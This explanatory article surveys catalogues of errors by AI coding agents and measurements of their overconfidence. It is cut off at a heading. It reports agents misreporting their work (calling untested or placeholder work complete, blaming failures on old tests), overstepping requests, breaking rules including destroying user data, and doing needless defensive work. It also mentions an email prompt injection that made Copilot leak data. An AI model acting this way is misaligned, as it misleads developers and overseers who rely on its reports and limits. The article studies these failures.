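# Cognitive biases in AI coding agents: how they are catalogued, how often people correct them, and what templates, schemas and interceptors achieve

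## What is a coding agent, and what does it mean to call its errors biases?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Coding agents repeatedly overrate their chance of success, report work they have not checked, and describe what they planned instead of what they did. Researchers and developers have begun to list these mistakes, often under names borrowed from the psychology of human judgement, and to build report forms, output formats and checking programs to counter them. Most of this work dates from 2026.

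### A short session

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". auth.ts holds login code, and a test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. The model at the centre of the agent can only produce text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request for one action such as editing a file. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action and passes the result back.

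In the first turn of the session, the model asks the harness to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. In the second, the model asks to read auth.ts and the test file. In the third, it edits auth.ts and asks for the tests to be run again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it makes no tool call and only sends the developer a message: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

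That message is the agent's self-report. It ends the session because the loop runs until the model produces output without a tool call. OpenAI's agent works the same way. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that every turn ends with a message to the user, which signals that the work is over and hands back control. Nothing in this basic loop compares the message with what happened. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, such a session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

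According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the developer's machine. The tool calls and results in that file make up the action log. The model writes its self-report from its context window (the text it can take in at one time), and in a long session the harness replaces the older part of that text with a summary. The report and the log can therefore differ even when nothing has malfunctioned.

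Suppose the third turn had stopped after the edit. The final message could have been identical, and the fix might even have been right. But the log would contain no test run after the edit, so "all three tests pass now" would be an unverified claim, meaning a statement in a self-report that nothing in the action log establishes. If the model had instead rewritten the tests until they passed, the log would confirm the claim even though the login code was still broken.

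### Bias as a departure from a norm

In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a norm of judgement. The idea goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people estimate probabilities and quantities by rules of thumb that usually work well but produce systematic, predictable errors. In their introductory example, people judge objects with sharper outlines to be nearer, so they tend to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. The norm is the measured distance, and the error is a bias because its direction is predictable under known conditions. Someone who guessed too far and too near equally often, whatever the weather, would be inaccurate but not biased in this sense.

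The norm for judging a coding agent depends on what the agent got wrong. When it estimates its chance of success, the norm is its true success rate. An agent that gives itself an 80% chance on each of a hundred tasks and completes fifty is overconfident by 30 percentage points, which no single failure could have shown. When it describes work it has already done, the norm is the action log. Comparing one claim with the log is enough to establish an error, but it takes many comparisons to establish a tendency such as narrative drift, in which an agent's self-reports resemble its stated plan more than its actions.

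The developer's instruction is the norm for judging what the agent should have done at all. It is the loosest of the norms, because instructions leave room for interpretation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contrasts a request for a concise summary with a request for a summary of three sentences. An observer can check whether a summary has three sentences, but two reasonable people may disagree about whether it is concise, and therefore about whether the agent made an error.

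### How the idea reached code generation

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, applied the psychologists' method to models that write code. They mainly studied Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares little more than its name with the present agent. They used a known human bias to hypothesize how the model might fail, then altered ordinary programming problems to provoke that failure while leaving the task essentially unchanged. They checked whether accuracy fell and whether the wrong answers were of the predicted kind. I think the second check matters more, since almost any disturbance might lower accuracy.

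Jones and Steinhardt drew on the framing effect, people's tendency to answer equivalent questions differently when the wording changes, to test whether a code model relies on irrelevant text. They placed an unrelated function before each of 164 standard problems. The function's body was a single useless line, such as one that prints a greeting. Codex solved 32.9% of the unaltered problems and between 2.4% and 10.6% of the altered ones, depending on the line. It copied the useless line into its answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 4.5% without the unrelated function.

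Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first value. Tversky and Kahneman found that people's median estimate of the share of African countries in the United Nations was 25% if they first considered whether it was above or below 10%, and 45% if the first figure was 65%. Jones and Steinhardt tested for a similar effect in code by putting the opening lines of a correct answer, followed by a loop that did the wrong thing, in front of the problem. When the prompt supplied at least one correct line to continue from, the first line of that loop appeared in 32% to 61% of Codex's solutions. Codex often blended the faulty solution with correct code instead of copying the whole function, which supports the comparison with anchoring.

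The remaining tests concerned habit and shortcuts:

- People judge things that come easily to mind to be more common. Programmers more often square numbers and then add them than add first and square the sum, or so Jones and Steinhardt supposed; they did not count. When they asked for the rarer order, Codex's accuracy fell from 50% to 17%, and in most of the failures it wrote the commoner order. The test had only twelve combinations of operations.
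- People also swap a hard question for an easier one. Asked for a function that adds its inputs but bears a name like "product_plus_2", Codex went from 100% correct to under 5%, and in 52% to 80% of cases its code followed the name.

Jones and Steinhardt used the second idea to design a test with higher stakes. They asked Codex for code to delete the files that import all of several named packages. Codex was right on 90% of prompts that named one or two packages, but on at least 80% of prompts that named three or more, it wrote code that wrongly deleted files. This code typically deleted files that imported any one of the packages, or files that imported just the first.

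These figures come from a long-superseded model that was never an agent. It completed a function in one go, with no tools, no tests to run and no report to write. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies had found on classic psychological puzzles. That may partly reflect how often the puzzles appear in print, and similar effects still appear in less familiar settings. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws, lists reports of framing effects in mathematical reasoning and of anchoring in agents that act as sellers.

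### The dispute over the word

The case for calling these errors biases depends on experiments like the file-deletion test. A named bias comes with a prediction about the direction of the error and a known way to provoke it. The name also helps researchers recognise the same failure in many programs that share no lines of code, which matters because coding agents almost never produce the same output twice.

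Critics first object that calling an agent's errors "cognitive biases" suggests it has a mind. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models are common and spreading. They grant that the terms are often useful but worry about the assumptions that come with them, such as the assumption that models should be evaluated on tests designed for people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews similar complaints about other words, including Mills and Angell's objection that "hallucination" ordinarily means perceiving something that is not there, whereas a language model that invents a fact has perceived nothing.

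A second objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed that agents have no minds, is that the name of a pattern can be mistaken for its cause. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology*, complained that parts of his own field had replaced theories with restatements of the phenomenon and "one-word explanations". Similarly, saying that an agent called an untested fix finished because it is overconfident is circular if the only evidence of overconfidence is that it calls untested fixes finished. Jones and Steinhardt recognized this problem, noting that a model trained to predict likely text may complete a function with a useless line because real files that contain one empty stub function tend to contain others. If so, "framing effect" correctly describes what Codex did but does not explain why.

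*CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of such biases in language models, uses its terms for behaviour that functionally resembles human bias but is produced by quite different mechanisms. Its experiments also found traces of the biases in the models' internal activity. Altering that activity weakened some of the biases, with side effects that varied by type of bias. A bias label may therefore sometimes refer to something inside a model, but this has to be shown case by case, and the interventions did not include prominent proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

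The most workable answer I know of comes from accident investigation. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents with AI agents into system factors (training, standing instructions, harness code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information at hand) and cognitive errors. They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in how an agent took in information, understood it, decided or acted. They call these errors "an analytic category" and attribute no human-like mental state to the agent. For example, an agent adding payments to a website makes an error of observation if it plans a route that already exists in the code, and an error of decision if it builds its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available.

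In this scheme, a cognitive error is the factor closest to the incident, but it arises from the other factors. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that fails to correct a bug because the harness does not show it all the error messages. The remedy is to change the harness, though from outside the failure looks like inattention and a bias catalogue might well classify it that way. Ezell and colleagues' framework is a proposal, and its one worked case shows that applying it can require detailed evidence. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They recommend keeping full logs, including the model's written reasoning,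 but warn that this reasoning does not always match how the model reached its output.

An agent bias here means an error that an agent makes repeatedly in the same direction. The term does not imply that the agent has a mind or that the error has a particular cause.

### The developer's biases

The person at the keyboard has biases as well, and some of the literature with "cognitive bias" and "AI" in its titles is about that person. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers, half of them students, work on their own projects for an hour each while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and linked 983 of them, or 48.8%, to at least one bias in the developer. Of the 808 actions that involved a language model, they linked 456, or 56.4%. (The paper's abstract presents 56.4% as the share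 of biased actions that involved a model; by the paper's own counts that share is 46.4%.)

The most common pattern in the work with models was a preference for quick results over sound ones. The second most common was undue trust in whatever the model suggested. One participant, who did not want to deal with HTML, pasted in ChatGPT's complete solution without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with a second assistant, and after seven minutes he had a version that ran without errors.

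I would not give the percentages much weight. Researchers discussed the labels until they agreed, and the scheme is broad enough to count a "thank you" to the assistant as a bias, though it is hard to see what norm of judgement that violates. The label also barely predicted wasted work, since developers later undid or discarded 29.8% of the biased actions involving a model and 29.5% of all actions involving a model. Using an older set of categories, Zhou and colleagues linked 47.1% of all actions to a bias, close to the 45.7% that Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found among developers working without language models. The participants mostly used chat assistants, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents that edit and run code themselves.

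Still, the distinction it draws is useful. When an agent reports a fix it never tested and the developer merges it unread, each violates a different norm, and a remedy for one error may not correct the other. The two kinds of error can also contribute to each other through the prompt. A developer who wrongly believes that a bug is in auth.ts may say so in the request, and the agent may then search nowhere else. Measuring the hint's effect would require running the task again without it. PROBE-SWE, a benchmark for software decisions, makes roughly this comparison. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) introduced the benchmark, and *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) describes how it pairs each dilemma that contains a biased cue with a version that does not.

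## How are catalogues of agent biases made, and what is in them?

A catalogue of agent biases is a list of named errors, usually with a definition and an example of each. Some researchers start from psychology's list of human biases and test agents for them. Others read the logs of many developers and group the errors they find. Some developers have compiled catalogues from the corrections they gave an agent on their own projects. The method limits which errors a catalogue can include and affects what its counts mean.

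### From psychology's list downwards

Jones and Steinhardt started with named biases, such as framing and anchoring, and then looked for matching errors in Codex. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) does the same with agents that can search for information. It uses the order of items to test for anchoring. To test for sunk cost, the tendency to persist because of effort already spent, it gives the agent a prewritten history that ends in a dead end. To test for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, it introduces a hypothesis.

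An experimenter who works this way has to say in advance what the error will look like, so the prediction can fail. But psychologists drew up the list for people. When Zhou and colleagues applied their categories to developers, none of the actions they recorded fit "conspiracy", which means seeing meaning in data or events where there is none. An agent might make no errors that fit some of the other categories, and it might make errors that have no obvious place in a list of human biases. For example, it may break a rule because the harness's summary of a long session left the rule out.

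### From many developers' logs upwards

The main catalogue built from logs comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They gathered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (project files stored with their change history). Developers had published 14,789 of the sessions with SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and had chosen to share the other 5,785 through Entire.io, which logs command-line sessions. About 59% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest at the command line. Claude Code was the agent in 6,648 sessions, but 8,631 editor sessions don't record which agent the developer used.

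Tang and colleagues counted an error only if the developer corrected it or pushed back in the conversation. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. For each error, the model wrote a record that described it and quoted the relevant turns with their numbers. This first pass produced 29,896 records.

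Many of these records were wrong. When the researchers read 100 of them, they found that the model had criticised agents for conduct that no developer had objected to, and had drawn conclusions about things the log did not show. They defined eight kinds of unsupported record and had GPT-5.4 check every record against the quotations in it. This second pass kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records, or 53.9%. The most common reason for rejection, at 35.68%, was that the record said the agent had not done something it might have done outside the visible chat. If an exported conversation is missing tool calls, an agent's accurate account of its own work can look false.

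The eight definitions helped filter out false positives. When Tang and colleagues removed them from the prompt in a test, the share of records kept rose from 56.2% to 74.0%, and 27 of the 30 newly kept records they read were false positives. Two annotators reviewed 200 records kept with the definitions in place and estimated a precision of 0.93, meaning about 93 in 100 described a genuine breakdown. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes, rating each from 0 to 2, where 2 meant the model had caught everything. The average was 1.77.

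Two researchers derived the categories from the records. They independently described 100 records in their own words, merged their labels into categories, and revised these over three rounds as GPT-5.4 applied them to the whole set. They then labelled another 100 records separately and chose exactly the same form or forms of error for 79% of them. Agreement averaged 78% across everything they labelled, but was only 65% for the cause of the error. These are raw percentages, which include agreement by chance. Tang and colleagues preferred them to Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, because kappa can be low when a few labels dominate, even if annotators usually agree.

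The catalogue has seven forms, with these shares of the 16,118 episodes:

- **Developer constraint violation (38.33%).** The agent breaks a rule that the developer stated. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.
- **Misread developer intent (26.95%).** A developer asked whether a page could be paginated. The agent added infinite scroll, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.
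- **Inaccurate self-reporting (22.58%).** Asked to verify a task in full, an agent answered that all ten parts were complete and the feature worked. The developer's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column.
- **Faulty implementation (17.82%).** An agent asked for more tests wrote one that expected the year 1961 where the code returned 1936. The test was wrong.
- **Wrong project diagnosis (11.56%).** An agent blamed a failed website build on stale configuration and said that the files named in the error did not exist in the project. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors in the same files.
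- **Self-initiated overreach (10.20%).** A developer asked why one slide was in landscape. The agent changed the proportions of the slides, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.
- **Operational execution error (2.87%).** An agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, did not accept.

Another 0.34% of episodes fit none of these. The shares add up to more than 130% because three episodes in ten have more than one label. The slide episode, for instance, counts as both overreach and misread intent. Of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, 27.56% also involve a broken constraint, as when an agent wrongly reports that it has met a condition.

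These are also shares of episodes, not sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting makes up 22.58% of episodes, or about 3,640. Even if each had occurred in a different session, they would affect only 17.7% of sessions. Agents may misreport their work more often than this, because the count misses cases where the developer never noticed the false report or fixed the code without comment.

An error can make up a large share of failures without agents being especially prone to it. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, agents fell short of what a rule required in 77.1% of failures and overstepped a rule in only 20.8%. The shares differed because most of the rules demanded an action. Agents failed at nearly the same rate on those rules (23.8%) as on rules that set limits (20.8%). Constraint violation may likewise lead Tang and colleagues' list partly because developers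 state so many constraints.

Only some of the seven forms look like biases in the sense of errors that tend to go in one direction. Inaccurate self-reporting fits, because Tang and colleagues describe agents consistently presenting partial or unverified work as complete. Faulty code can be wrong in any direction. Overreach has a direction by definition, but a count of cases where agents did too much cannot show that they overreach more often than they do too little.

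*ParanoiaEval* (2026) catalogues the opposite error, unnecessary defensive work in coding sessions. Its researchers screened logs, labelled what they found by consensus and checked the resulting situations on held-out material. They grouped the situations under avoidance, transfer, mitigation and acceptance, the usual headings for ways of handling risk. The catalogue is partly top-down, since these headings did not come from the logs.

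### Complaints outside the logs

Developers' public complaints are another source for these catalogues. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models, several of them devoted to coding. They wrote a first catalogue from 120 posts that described a failure, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds of failure missing from the catalogue. The final version has 23 categories, and a model-based classifier found 6,623 instances of them in 4,367 posts.

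The most common problem, at 15.4% of instances, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Tang and colleagues do not list this separately. Misreported actions made up 10.3% and unwarranted certainty 3.6%. Mittal and colleagues deliberately left out pure limits of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, so their list has no counterpart to faulty implementation.

They then asked 73 experienced users which of the failures they had met, showing each category to between 14 and 17 people with a short scenario. Thirteen of 17 had met unwarranted certainty. Thirteen of 16 had met excessive flattery or apology, though nobody had mentioned it when asked beforehand to recall a failure. Across the 23 categories, ranking by number of Reddit reports had almost no relation to ranking by the share of users who had met each failure (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 means identical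 order). The groups were small, but the result is a good reason not to treat a failure's share of complaints as its frequency. Logs are less selective than posts, since a developer need not be annoyed enough to complain publicly, but they still depend on someone objecting.

### From one person's corrections

A developer writing at xbio.pages.dev had kept the logs of 4,674 sessions with Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Two Claude models picked out possible corrections, and the developer confirmed 95 from 29 of the most active sessions. By reading and grouping such corrections, the developer arrived at seven categories:

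- premature completion (28 events);
- guidance neglect, in which the answer was in the project's documents but the agent did not look (27);
- explaining away a failed test instead of investigating it (13);
- design choices that broke the project's established patterns (9);
- security negligence, such as leaving passwords in the code (8);
- denying responsibility for a problem, then fixing it after pushback (5);
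- blaming the agent's own failures on old or unreliable tests (5).

One agent dismissed a test failure as a pre-existing fault. The project required every test to pass before a merge, so the agent's own changes must have caused the failure.

The developer thinks the listed biases all stem from agents' tendency to optimise for reaching "done" instead of a correct result. The 95 events are consistent with that, but they all come from the developer's own busiest sessions, and the developer also classified them. The developer acknowledges that a taxonomy from one user probably has blind spots. The high count for guidance neglect may also be partly due to the amount of guidance, since the developer's projects contain 343 rule files with 157 lines of explicit prohibitions.

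The post also describes how the developer tried to fix these problems, first by writing prohibitions and then by adding a hook (a script that the harness runs automatically at a set point) to check each file edit for known bad patterns. The developer later added checklists and then a separate tool for looking up the current versions of software packages. The developer still catches problems by hand every day. The post gives no error counts from before and after each fix, so readers cannot tell which ones helped.

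*A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) describes 22 error patterns from more than 660 hours of work with Claude on legal research, not programming. When Claude made a mistake, Beyer asked it what type of mistake it was and kept the names that seemed to fit. One pattern, "completeness illusion", is a partial analysis presented as a full one. In "verification-induced fabrication", a model asked to verify its work confirms it without rechecking. "Prior decay" is the gradual loss of constraints set earlier in a long collaboration.

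Beyer's best argument for so many names is that different patterns may need different remedies. According to Beyer, frameworks from Microsoft and from NIST, the American standards institute, each put six of these patterns under a single heading such as "hallucination". But more source material may help a model that invents something to fill a gap, while it may hurt one that is already drawing on the wrong material.

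The weakness is in how the names arose. One of Beyer's patterns, "retrospective coherence bias", is a model's tendency to give a tidy and usually false account of why it went wrong. If the pattern is real, Claude's explanations of its own mistakes are poor evidence about their causes. Beyer reports that the patterns' trigger conditions gave useful warnings across more than 80 sessions, but those sessions were part of the same collaboration that produced the patterns.

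*Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* (2026) catalogues phrases that can make unfinished work sound like a sensible engineering decision, including "backward compatible", "minimal diff", "for now" and "we can revisit later". Its proposed fix is a list of forbidden phrases and a hook that detects them. A program can find the phrases easily, but all of them have honest uses, and a minimal change is often what the developer wanted. Measuring how often the wording hides unfinished work would require comparing the flagged messages with the work itself.

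Other practitioners attach a remedy to each entry. Crosley (2026), in *what actually breaks unsupervised*, describes seven failure modes from more than 500 autonomous sessions, each with a detection sign and a fix. A post on Cursor's forum, *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, includes "maturity collapse", treating written, tested, reviewed and accepted code as equivalent. Its remedy is to track implementation, evidence and review separately. IT Revolution's *Vibe Coding Failure Patterns and Solution Guide* (2025) covers agents that claim to have tests when they wrote none, and advises developers to run the tests independently and routinely ask for their output.

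Beyer's taxonomy, Crosley's list, the phrase list, the forum post and the categories at xbio.pages.dev each rest on one author's judgement. They are useful as sources of hypotheses, but any counts they give describe one person's experience.

### A project that recorded its fixes

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) is the closest thing to a study that pairs each named bias with a counted correction and a fix, though it records failures rather than biases. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi followed a personal repository of text files and small scripts for six weeks while three agent tools worked on it. He required a log entry for every repeatable failure, with its fix and the reason for it.

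The ledger records 118 failures. The largest categories are stale documentation (48), wrong facts stated by an agent (20), technical failures of the agent software or its provider (14), and "other" (14). The rest are synchronisation problems (6), destructive or risky actions (6), broken rules (4), risks to secrets or privacy (4), and malformed output or crashes (2). These categories are kinds of failure rather than biases, and several have little to do with an agent's judgement.

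For 57 failures, the fix was only to correct the affected document or record. Another 38 led to executable code, such as a hook or an automatic check, and 23 led to a written rule. A failure of the same kind recurred after 39 of the fixes. After eight others, no such failure recurred for at least a week. The outcome of the remaining 71 is unknown, mostly because the study ended too soon. The ledger's counts also depend on how hard people looked for failures. Two audits on a single day produced 35 of the 48 entries for stale documentation.

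Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then recreated the conditions of five failures in copies of the repository, with and without the fix. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times in each condition:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check before changes are saved | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined the task) |
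| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before changes are saved | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a destructive command | Hook that inspects commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined every time | Declined every time |

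Only the outdated counts recurred, and the check stopped them. The runs are too few to establish an effect, and the original failures occurred with other models. Three of the failures may have disappeared because the newer model avoids them, or because the recreated task lacked whatever triggered them. The time estimates are the entry closest to a bias of judgement. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent overestimated the time at least twofold in two of three runs without the written rule and in two of three with it.

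The command hook blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions during normal work, but it also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command. The ledger does not record corrections made only in conversation, so it cannot be used to determine how often a person had to step in.

### Do the categories hold up?

The simplest way to test whether others can apply a category is to compare two coders' labels. Two people agreed reasonably well when they used Tang and colleagues' forms, as did two annotators who labelled 95 posts for Mittal and colleagues, with an average kappa of 0.71. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used two models, which reached a kappa of 0.65 on the category of failure, and more than half of their disagreements involved "other". At xbio.pages.dev, a model chose the developer's category for 78.9% of events, which tests the model's labelling but not the developer's. *Physics Is All You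 Need?* (2026) describes a scientific program that an agent built under one physicist's supervision. The agent also reviewed the classification of the physicist's interventions. The paper acknowledges that this review is no substitute for an independent human coder.

Even when labels agree, a category's boundaries can be unclear. Tang and colleagues define constraint violation as breaking an instruction the developer stated literally. Their fullest example is an agent whose changes to a cloud service destroyed user data and then risked destroying more. According to the record, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a literal instruction.

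It is less clear whether new data would produce the same categories. Tang and colleagues used a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, to repeat their procedure on 500 sessions. It found 362 episodes against GPT-5.4's 340, with a similar mix of forms. The similar results are reassuring about the labelling, but both models worked from the same definitions. Better support for the categories comes from people who identified the same behaviour independently. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), for example, describes agents that declared features complete when they had written only placeholders. False completion also appears in Tang and colleagues' logs, in the Reddit posts and in the corrections at xbio.pages.dev.

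Other categories depend more on the setting. Constraint violations made up 49.49% of episodes at the command line and 32.26% in editors. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) compares MAST, a 14-part list of failures in multi-agent systems, with a 32-part list made for Claude Code. The Claude Code list has categories for the phases of one agent's work (planning, editing and verifying) instead of the roles of different agents.

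The hardest test of a catalogue is whether it helps predict later breakdowns. In Tang and colleagues' data, the next session in the same repository had a breakdown 51.9% of the time after a session with one, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Each form of breakdown also tended to recur. Operational errors were about four times as likely as chance to reappear in the next session with a breakdown, and faulty implementation was 1.6 times as likely. Part of this may reflect the people and projects involved, since a demanding developer will push back in session after session.

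The developer at xbio.pages.dev removed the corrections from the 95 events and asked a small Claude model to spot the errors from the agent's behaviour. It caught 57% of the premature completions but only 33% of the guidance neglect, which is hard to see without knowing what the neglected documents contain. This tests recognition after the fact, whereas Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays are closer to a test of prediction, because they recreated the conditions of a known failure to see whether it would occur. It occurred in one of the four tasks the agent completed.

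### One behaviour, several names

Inconsistent vocabulary makes these catalogues harder to compare, and "drift" is the worst case. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) uses "narrative drift" for story-like escalation over a conversation, not for reports that follow the plan instead of the actions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi uses "drift" for documentation that has gone out of date, and IT Revolution uses "instruction drift" for a gradual departure from instructions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) studies the gap between coding agents' plans, actions and reports under the heading of a "narrative layer".

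The table below matches entries by definition, and the matches are approximate. Each column's figures have a different denominator: episodes for Tang and colleagues, reported failures for Mittal and colleagues, and confirmed corrections for xbio.pages.dev. A dash means the catalogue has no separate entry.

| Behaviour | Tang and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues | xbio.pages.dev | Names elsewhere |
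|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports unfinished or unchecked work as done | Inaccurate self-reporting (22.58%) | Execution misrepresentation (10.3%) | Premature completion (28 of 95) | Beyer: completeness illusion; Cursor forum: maturity collapse |
| Breaks or overlooks a stated rule | Developer constraint violation (38.33%) | Instruction violation (13.0%) | Guidance neglect (27 of 95) | Hassanzadeh Aliabadi: rule violation; Beyer: prior decay, if the rule came early in a long collaboration |
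| Does more than the developer asked | Self-initiated overreach (10.20%) | Unsanctioned scope expansion (7.5%) | – | – |
| Gives a wrong account of a fault | Wrong project diagnosis (11.56%) | Environment misrepresentation (3.2%), if it misstates the state of the project | Explain-away-first (13 of 95); blame deflection (5 of 95) | – |
| Leaves out required work and gives an excuse | – | Premature termination (4.5%), with or without an excuse | Deflect-then-capitulate (5 of 95) | Cursor forum: responsibility externalization |
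| Departs from the agreed plan | – | Execution deviation (11.5%) | – | *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*: divergence |
| Expresses more certainty than it should | – | Confidence miscalibration (3.6%) | – | Beyer: confidence calibration |

The last row has little in it because a complaint can show that an agent sounded sure and was wrong, but measuring overconfidence also requires a success rate, which can't be calculated from a collection of failures.

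## How overconfident are coding agents about their own work?

Overconfidence is the gap between an agent's stated chance of success and its actual success rate, averaged over many tasks. An agent with no measured overconfidence may therefore still be unable to predict which tasks it will fail.

### A ten-task example

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and complete the same three. Agent A gives itself a 30% chance of success on every task. Agent B gives itself a 90% chance on each of the three tasks it completes and 80% on each of the seven it fails.

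Agent A's average estimate is 30%, which equals its success rate, so its overconfidence is zero. Agent B's average estimate is 83%, so it is overconfident by 53 percentage points.

An agent is well calibrated if its estimated chances of success match how often it succeeds. For example, it should succeed on about 30% of the tasks to which it gives a 30% chance. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the estimates into bins, often ten of equal width, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average estimate and the success rate. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of tasks.

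Agent A's estimates all fall in one bin, where the average estimate and the success rate are both 30%, so its calibration error is 0. Agent B's 90% estimates are too low by 0.1, since all three of those tasks succeeded. Its 80% estimates are too high by 0.8, since all seven failed. Its calibration error is (3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.59.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to the tasks that succeed. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success received the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. Three successes and seven failures make 21 pairs. Agent A's estimates tie in all of them, so its AUROC is 10.5/21 = 0.5, no better than chance. Agent B gives the success a higher estimate in all 21, so its AUROC is 1.

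| | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 53 points | 0.59 | 1 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a developer decide which work to review. Agent B's ratings are badly wrong as probabilities, but a developer who reviewed everything rated below 85% would find every failure. A simple correction could also fix Agent B's ratings, while no rescaling could make Agent A's informative.

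Studies often add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A lower score is better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) evaluates coding agents with all three measures. Agent A's Brier score is 0.21 and Agent B's is 0.45.

### One hundred tasks, three models

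*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for coding agents. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files.

A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success. An agent's "own work" therefore means work by the same model, and the estimating agent had no memory of it. The estimating agent could read the project but not modify it or see the test results. It saw the task description and existing code before the work, the steps taken so far during the work, and the description and finished patch (the set of code changes) afterward.

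After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average against a true rate of 35%, Gemini 77% against 22%, and Claude 61% against 27%. The table also gives the results from before the work and from a review prompt that asked for bugs.

| Model and true success rate | When and how asked | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 35 points | 0.35 | 0.62 |
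| | After | 39 points | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 26 points | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 77 points | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 55 points | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 37 points | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After | 34 points | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 20 points | 0.24 | 0.64 |

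The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another.

Someone who, like Agent A, forecast each model's overall success rate for every task would have had Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' own task-by-task forecasts were worse, with best (lowest) scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 reported by Kaddour and colleagues. However, nobody knows a model's success rate before it has tried some tasks.

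### Why more information did not help

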